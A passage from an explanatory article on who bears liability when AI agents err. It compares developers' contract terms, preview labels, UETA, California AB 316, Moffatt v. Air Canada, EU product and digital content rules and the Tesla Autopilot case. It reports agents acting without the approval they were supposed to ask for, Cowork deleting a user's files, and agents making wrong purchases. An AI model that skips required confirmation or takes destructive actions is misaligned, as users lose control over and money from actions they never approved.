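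| Google, consumers (May 2024) | User responsible for the account | Not compared | None | Greater of 12 months' fees and $200 | Not compared |
| xAI, consumers (April 2026) | User responsible | Not compared | None | Greater of fees paid and $100 | Not compared |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI under these limits, or $120 from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, so the customer can still claim direct losses up to the limit. Anthropic's consumer terms also exclude direct losses as far as the law allows, so the customer may recover less than $120. The limit applies if a court rejects that exclusion.

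Businesses get better terms than consumers in some respects. OpenAI promises business customers that its services will conform to the documentation in all material respects, so a company could complain if a documented confirmation prompt never appeared. It makes no such promise to individuals who pay for the same feature. Both developers also defend business customers against certain intellectual property infringement claims, but that protection doesn't cover errors such as an agent emailing the wrong client.

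Consumers also accept more liability to Anthropic than its business customers do. An individual agrees to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of the service, including Claude's actions. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a company agrees to this mainly for claims over data it supplied or its own breaches of the rules. This difference is odd because individuals are less able to pay. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for such an indemnity.

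### What the preview label changes

The research-preview label changes almost nothing for an individual. OpenAI's service terms provide previews "as-is" and exclude them from any indemnity, but its consumer terms already provide everything "as is" and offer individuals no indemnity. Anthropic's consumer terms set the same limit on liability for a preview as for a finished product.

A beta or preview label can limit how much a business can recover from the developer. Under its business agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services and warns that they haven't undergone the same security measures and audits as its other services. ConductAtlas also found the no-liability clause in the version of the agreement dated 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for previews to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less.

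Suppose a company has paid a developer $60,000 in the past year, and the developer's agent causes it $50,000 of direct damage for which the developer is otherwise liable. If the agent is a finished product, the company could recover the full amount under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's liability limit. If the agent is labeled a preview, the company could recover $1,000 from Anthropic and nothing from OpenAI. A small firm that has paid Anthropic only $500 would have a $500 limit with or without the preview label.

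The research-preview label can leave a business with less protection than a consumer. A person who has paid for six months of Anthropic's $200-a-month Max plan can claim up to $1,200 under the contract, while a business customer can claim no more than $1,000 for a preview.

When Anthropic ended Cowork's preview in April 2026, its Team and Enterprise customers therefore gained a higher limit on compensation, while Pro and Max subscribers gained nothing under the contract. The lower limit presumably still applied to Cowork's computer-use feature, which remained a preview. It is unclear which limit applies to Claude in Chrome, which some help pages still call a beta, and this could affect how much a Team customer with a $5,000 loss can recover.

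A preview label may be an honest warning about a product, but it also lets the developer offer less compensation if the product fails as warned. This makes OpenAI's choice to launch ChatGPT agent without the label look better. OpenAI considered the new agent riskier than Operator, but by not calling it a beta, it appears to have given its business customers the ordinary warranty and liability limit.

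Anthropic has slightly softened the warning. An archived version of its terms for business customers described previews as "not suitable for production use", meaning use in a company's real operations. The current version says only that they "may not be suitable", and it still includes the $1,000 limit.

### What a contract can't settle

There is a fair case for limiting the developer's liability. A developer that charges $20 a month can't know whether a customer will use the agent to order flour or to manage a $2 million property sale. If it had to insure every possible task, customers who only order flour would help pay to insure property sales. The customer also knows much better than the developer what is at stake, and can choose not to use the agent for high-stakes tasks.

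That argument works best for risks the customer can see. A customer can decide not to connect a bank account, but cannot repair a model that fails to ask for confirmation. Making the customer responsible for both gives the developer less reason to fix the model, though the risk of losing customers or getting bad publicity may still motivate it to do so.

Courts can also refuse to enforce parts of a contract. California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or deliberate injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also bars contracts from capping damages for deliberate injury. But most agent mishaps are accidents, and a company has far more freedom to limit what it pays for those.

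European consumers have more protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. OpenAI has separate terms for Europe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for customers of its Irish company still make the user responsible for all of Claude's actions, but a European court could decline to apply that clause in full.

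A contract also binds only the people who accepted it. A client who loses money because a user's agent misdirected an email never agreed to Anthropic's terms and can try to sue both Anthropic and the user. If the client sues Anthropic, Anthropic may ask an individual user to cover its costs under the indemnity. The user could then bear the loss without having written the email or known that the agent sent it. A court might find this unfair, but the user would have to pay a lawyer to challenge it.

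### Electronic agents in American law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers purchases made by computer programs. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to an electronic record, without a person's review. This definition fits a simple stock-ordering program, and it fits an AI agent making a purchase fairly well.

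Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no one knew of or reviewed their actions. A shop can therefore hold a buyer to an order that the buyer's agent placed overnight. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

In their official comments, the drafters explained that an electronic agent is a tool with "no independent volition of its own", so whoever uses it is generally responsible for its results. But they also foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. So far, it is safer to plan on the simpler view that the user is responsible.

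The Act also gives individuals a right to undo certain mistakes. Section 10 applies when a person makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Suppose a woman types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, which takes the order immediately without showing a summary. She can escape the order if she:

- promptly tells the shop about the error and that she didn't intend to be bound;
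- takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the shop tells her to;
- hasn't used the goods or benefited from them.

The shop can't remove this right in its terms. A customer who has had a chance to correct the order can't use section 10 to cancel it, so shops have a good reason to show a confirmation page.

However, this rule protects a person from the other side's software, and the usual problem with an AI agent is a mistake by the buyer's own software. If an agent mistakenly orders eleven bags of flour, the error wasn't "made by the individual", and the shop's website probably did show a summary page, which the agent clicked through. Section 10 then leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely lets a buyer cancel because of an error the seller had no reason to notice.

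Under section 10 of the Act, a shop that leaves out the confirmation page risks losing the sale. The Act creates no similar incentive for the developer of the buyer's agent, who loses nothing under that section if the agent fails to ask the user.

A California law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

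California's AB 316 matters for agents because developers advertise them as able to work alone. Under the law, a company can't escape a claim by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. The law also covers people who use AI, so a user whose agent sends a damaging email can't use that defense either.

AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't create a new right to sue, so the injured person must still show negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, and they can argue that others share the fault. A developer might argue, for example, that the user ignored a clear warning and approved the action. The Act doesn't cancel the liability limits in the developer's terms.

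### When a company's own chatbot is wrong

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known ruling on a company that tried to avoid responsibility for its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But it also linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow the reduction after travel.

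Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

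Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This reasoning has some relevance to developers who put a bold promise in an announcement and the warning on a help page, though the case concerned a specific false answer about a fare, not a general advertising claim.

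Moffatt's case helps people who deal with another company's AI much more than it helps people who use their own agent, because the reasoning that made Air Canada responsible for its chatbot could also make users responsible for agents that shop for them. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind courts, even in British Columbia. The ruling is sensible, but it decided a small claim, and lawyers sometimes rely on it too heavily.

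### The EU's rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, allows an injured person to claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers had long disagreed about whether it covered software.

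The new directive clearly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Agents already on sale before the directive's start date may still come under it, because a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can count as placing a new product on the market. Developers update agents often, so disputes over what counts as substantial seem likely.

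Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person, so the $100 minimum, the "as is" clause and a preview label would have no effect on such a claim. Courts consider how a company presented the product when they decide how much safety people could expect, but according to the directive's recitals, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

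A user's approval may still affect compensation, which national courts can reduce or refuse if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A developer could cite the click on "approve" as evidence of fault. The user could answer that the prompt hid the consequences, in which case the prompt's wording would be important evidence.

A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence resembles the argument for research previews, that some faults appear only in real use. The defence would be hard to apply to prompt injection, because developers warned about it in their own launch posts.

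The directive's main weakness for users of agents is that it doesn't cover purely financial loss, a breach of privacy by itself, or damage to data used even partly for professional purposes. It does cover death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of other data.

| What the agent does | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, if the agent was defective |
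| Deletes photos that the user can restore at no cost | Probably not, as there may be no material loss |
| Deletes a folder of work invoices | No |
| Buys the wrong plane ticket | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Sends a private message to a stranger | No, but data-protection law may help |
| Misuses a smart oven and causes a kitchen fire | Yes, if the agent was defective |

Barry reports that Cowork deleted 11 gigabytes of files while a user was recording a video of his first impressions. In Europe, a similar accident with a newer product could lead to a claim if the files were holiday films, but not if they were client work, even though Anthropic sells Cowork mainly for office work.

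The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove claims against careless developers and users of AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so people with purely financial losses must rely on national law and ordinary consumer rights.

Consumer rights under the EU's Digital Content Directive may matter more to agent users than the rules on defective products. The directive, which has applied since 2022, requires a digital service to match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. If the service doesn't, the consumer can ask the company to fix it and may be able to get a price reduction or end the contract.

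Admitting a shortcoming in advance releases a company from part of this duty only if the company tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts that. The label "research preview" is much too vague to meet this condition. A notice that the agent fails to ask before roughly one in ten actions that need approval, with its own box to tick, might meet it.

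### Advertising law and Tesla's Autopilot

Regulators are not party to a developer's terms with its users, so those terms can't settle whether an advertisement is misleading. According to ConductAtlas, Perplexity's terms say the company does not warrant that descriptions of its offerings are accurate. Such a clause may help the company against a customer who sues over a broken promise, but it would be a poor defence against a regulator who thinks the description deceived people.

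The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, explained in its 2013 guidance on online advertising that a disclosure can qualify a claim to stop it from being misleading, but can't cure a false one. "The agent can book your trip, but check the dates before you approve" would easily meet this standard. "You're always in control", with a note elsewhere that the agent sometimes acts without asking, is more doubtful.

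The FTC has acted against exaggerated claims about AI. In February 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that could supposedly replace human sales and customer service staff, over the company's claims about earnings and refunds. These cases show that a company needs evidence for what it claims an AI product can do, but they don't settle whether an approval prompt gives people real control.

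California's case against Tesla is the closest comparison for a bold claim combined with a cautious disclaimer. In 2022, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles complained about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla told customers that these features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous, but the department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names instead of correcting them.

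An administrative judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department adopted the decision in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing instead. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" that way in California and would not be suspended. Tesla has gone to court to overturn the finding.

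A driver who sees Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" label and then reads "keep your hands on the wheel" receives two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's Atlas announcement had a milder version of this problem because it advised users to monitor the work they delegated. Tesla eventually added "(Supervised)" to the system's name, which makes the caveat hard to miss. "Research preview" often appears just as prominently, but it doesn't tell customers to supervise anything.

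The analogy fails in other respects. The judge objected to names that described a capability the cars lacked, whereas agents can shop, write code and send email with nobody watching. Names such as Operator and Cowork also imply much less than "Full Self-Driving". If the agents' marketing is misleading, the problem is more likely to be the assurance that the user stays in control.

California has specific laws on how car companies advertise driver assistance, and a department that can stop a manufacturer from selling cars. No comparable agency licenses AI agents. Advice to supervise is also harder to follow for an agent's user, who may be responsible for several tasks in different windows, than for a driver watching one road. The Tesla decision concerned what a company may call its product, not who pays when the product causes a loss.

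### One wrong ticket, with and without a prompt

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy a ticket for a concert on Saturday, and the agent mistakenly chooses a nonrefundable $90 ticket for Friday. In one case, the agent asks, "Buy one ticket for Friday at 8 p.m. for $90?" and she clicks "approve" without noticing the day. In another, the agent buys the ticket without asking.

If she clicked "approve", she will almost certainly have to bear the loss. The seller provided exactly what she ordered and had no reason to suspect a mistake. She can't use section 10 either, because the seller's website showed an order summary before payment. The developer's agent made the error, but it also gave her a clear chance to stop the purchase, so the result isn't especially unfair.

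It would be less fair if the prompt had read only "Complete purchase for $90?", because she would have approved the price without seeing the date. Her position against the seller would be the same, but she could at least argue against the developer that the prompt gave her no real opportunity to find the mistake.

If the agent never asked her before buying, she probably still can't recover the money from the seller. She told the agent to buy a ticket and gave it a way to pay, and the law is likely to treat the agent as her tool. The seller doesn't know or care whether a prompt appeared on her screen. She would have a stronger case if she had told the agent something like "find a ticket, but don't buy it", because she could then argue that she never authorised a purchase.

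If an agent buys the wrong concert ticket with a user's credit card, her bank may not help, although OpenAI's terms direct users to their bank. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use isn't unauthorised if the cardholder gave actual, implied or apparent authority for it. A user who asked the agent to buy a ticket with her card probably gave that authority. She also can't dispute the charge on the ground that the seller delivered the wrong ticket, since the seller delivered the one the agent ordered.

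The missing prompt matters most in her claim against the developer. If the developer promised that the agent would ask before every purchase, the developer broke that promise. Her $90 loss is below every liability limit in the earlier table, so the main obstacle is the "as is" clause. She would probably have to argue that the developer's advertising misled her. OpenAI could respond that it has published how often its agents fail to ask, but probably few customers read a system card before buying a ticket.

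Provided the agent wasn't a preview, a business customer of OpenAI would be better off because it could rely on OpenAI's promise that the service matches its documentation. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it wouldn't remove the "as is" clause.

In the EU, a buyer can normally return something bought online within 14 days, whatever the seller's refund policy. This right would usually solve the problem if the agent had ordered the wrong saucepan, but it doesn't cover tickets for an event on a specific date. A European consumer could also make a claim against the developer, arguing that an agent that fails to ask doesn't match its description. She might get part of her subscription fee back, but whether she could also recover the $90 would depend on national law.

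| Claim | She clicked "approve" | The agent never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Refund from the seller | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless she had told the agent not to buy |
| Reversal by the card company | Very unlikely | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Developer, as an American consumer | Very weak if the prompt was clear | Arguable if the developer had promised a prompt |
| Developer, as an OpenAI business customer | Very weak if the prompt was clear | Fairly good, but not for a preview |
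| Developer, as an EU consumer | Weak if the prompt was clear | Better, because the service may not match its description |

Automatic approval falls between the two versions. If a classifier approved the Friday ticket, the user never saw a prompt, but the developer could argue that she had chosen that setting. That argument is weaker if the setting was the default. Anthropic's safety page makes her responsible for the purchase in either case.

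She would also need to prove what happened. Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot that its automatic check used, which could help either side. OpenAI says on its help page for ChatGPT agent that screenshots stay in the conversation until the user deletes them. It also warns that the compliance logs it provides to organisations include conversations but not the agent's individual actions. An employer investigating a purchase might therefore find the request for a Saturday ticket in those logs, but no record of how the agent came to buy one for Friday.

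Finally, most people probably wouldn't take legal action over $90. OpenAI's consumer terms require most American users to settle disputes through individual arbitration unless they opt out in time. The terms also bar class actions, in which many people with the same small loss could share the cost of a case. Users can still go to a small claims court.
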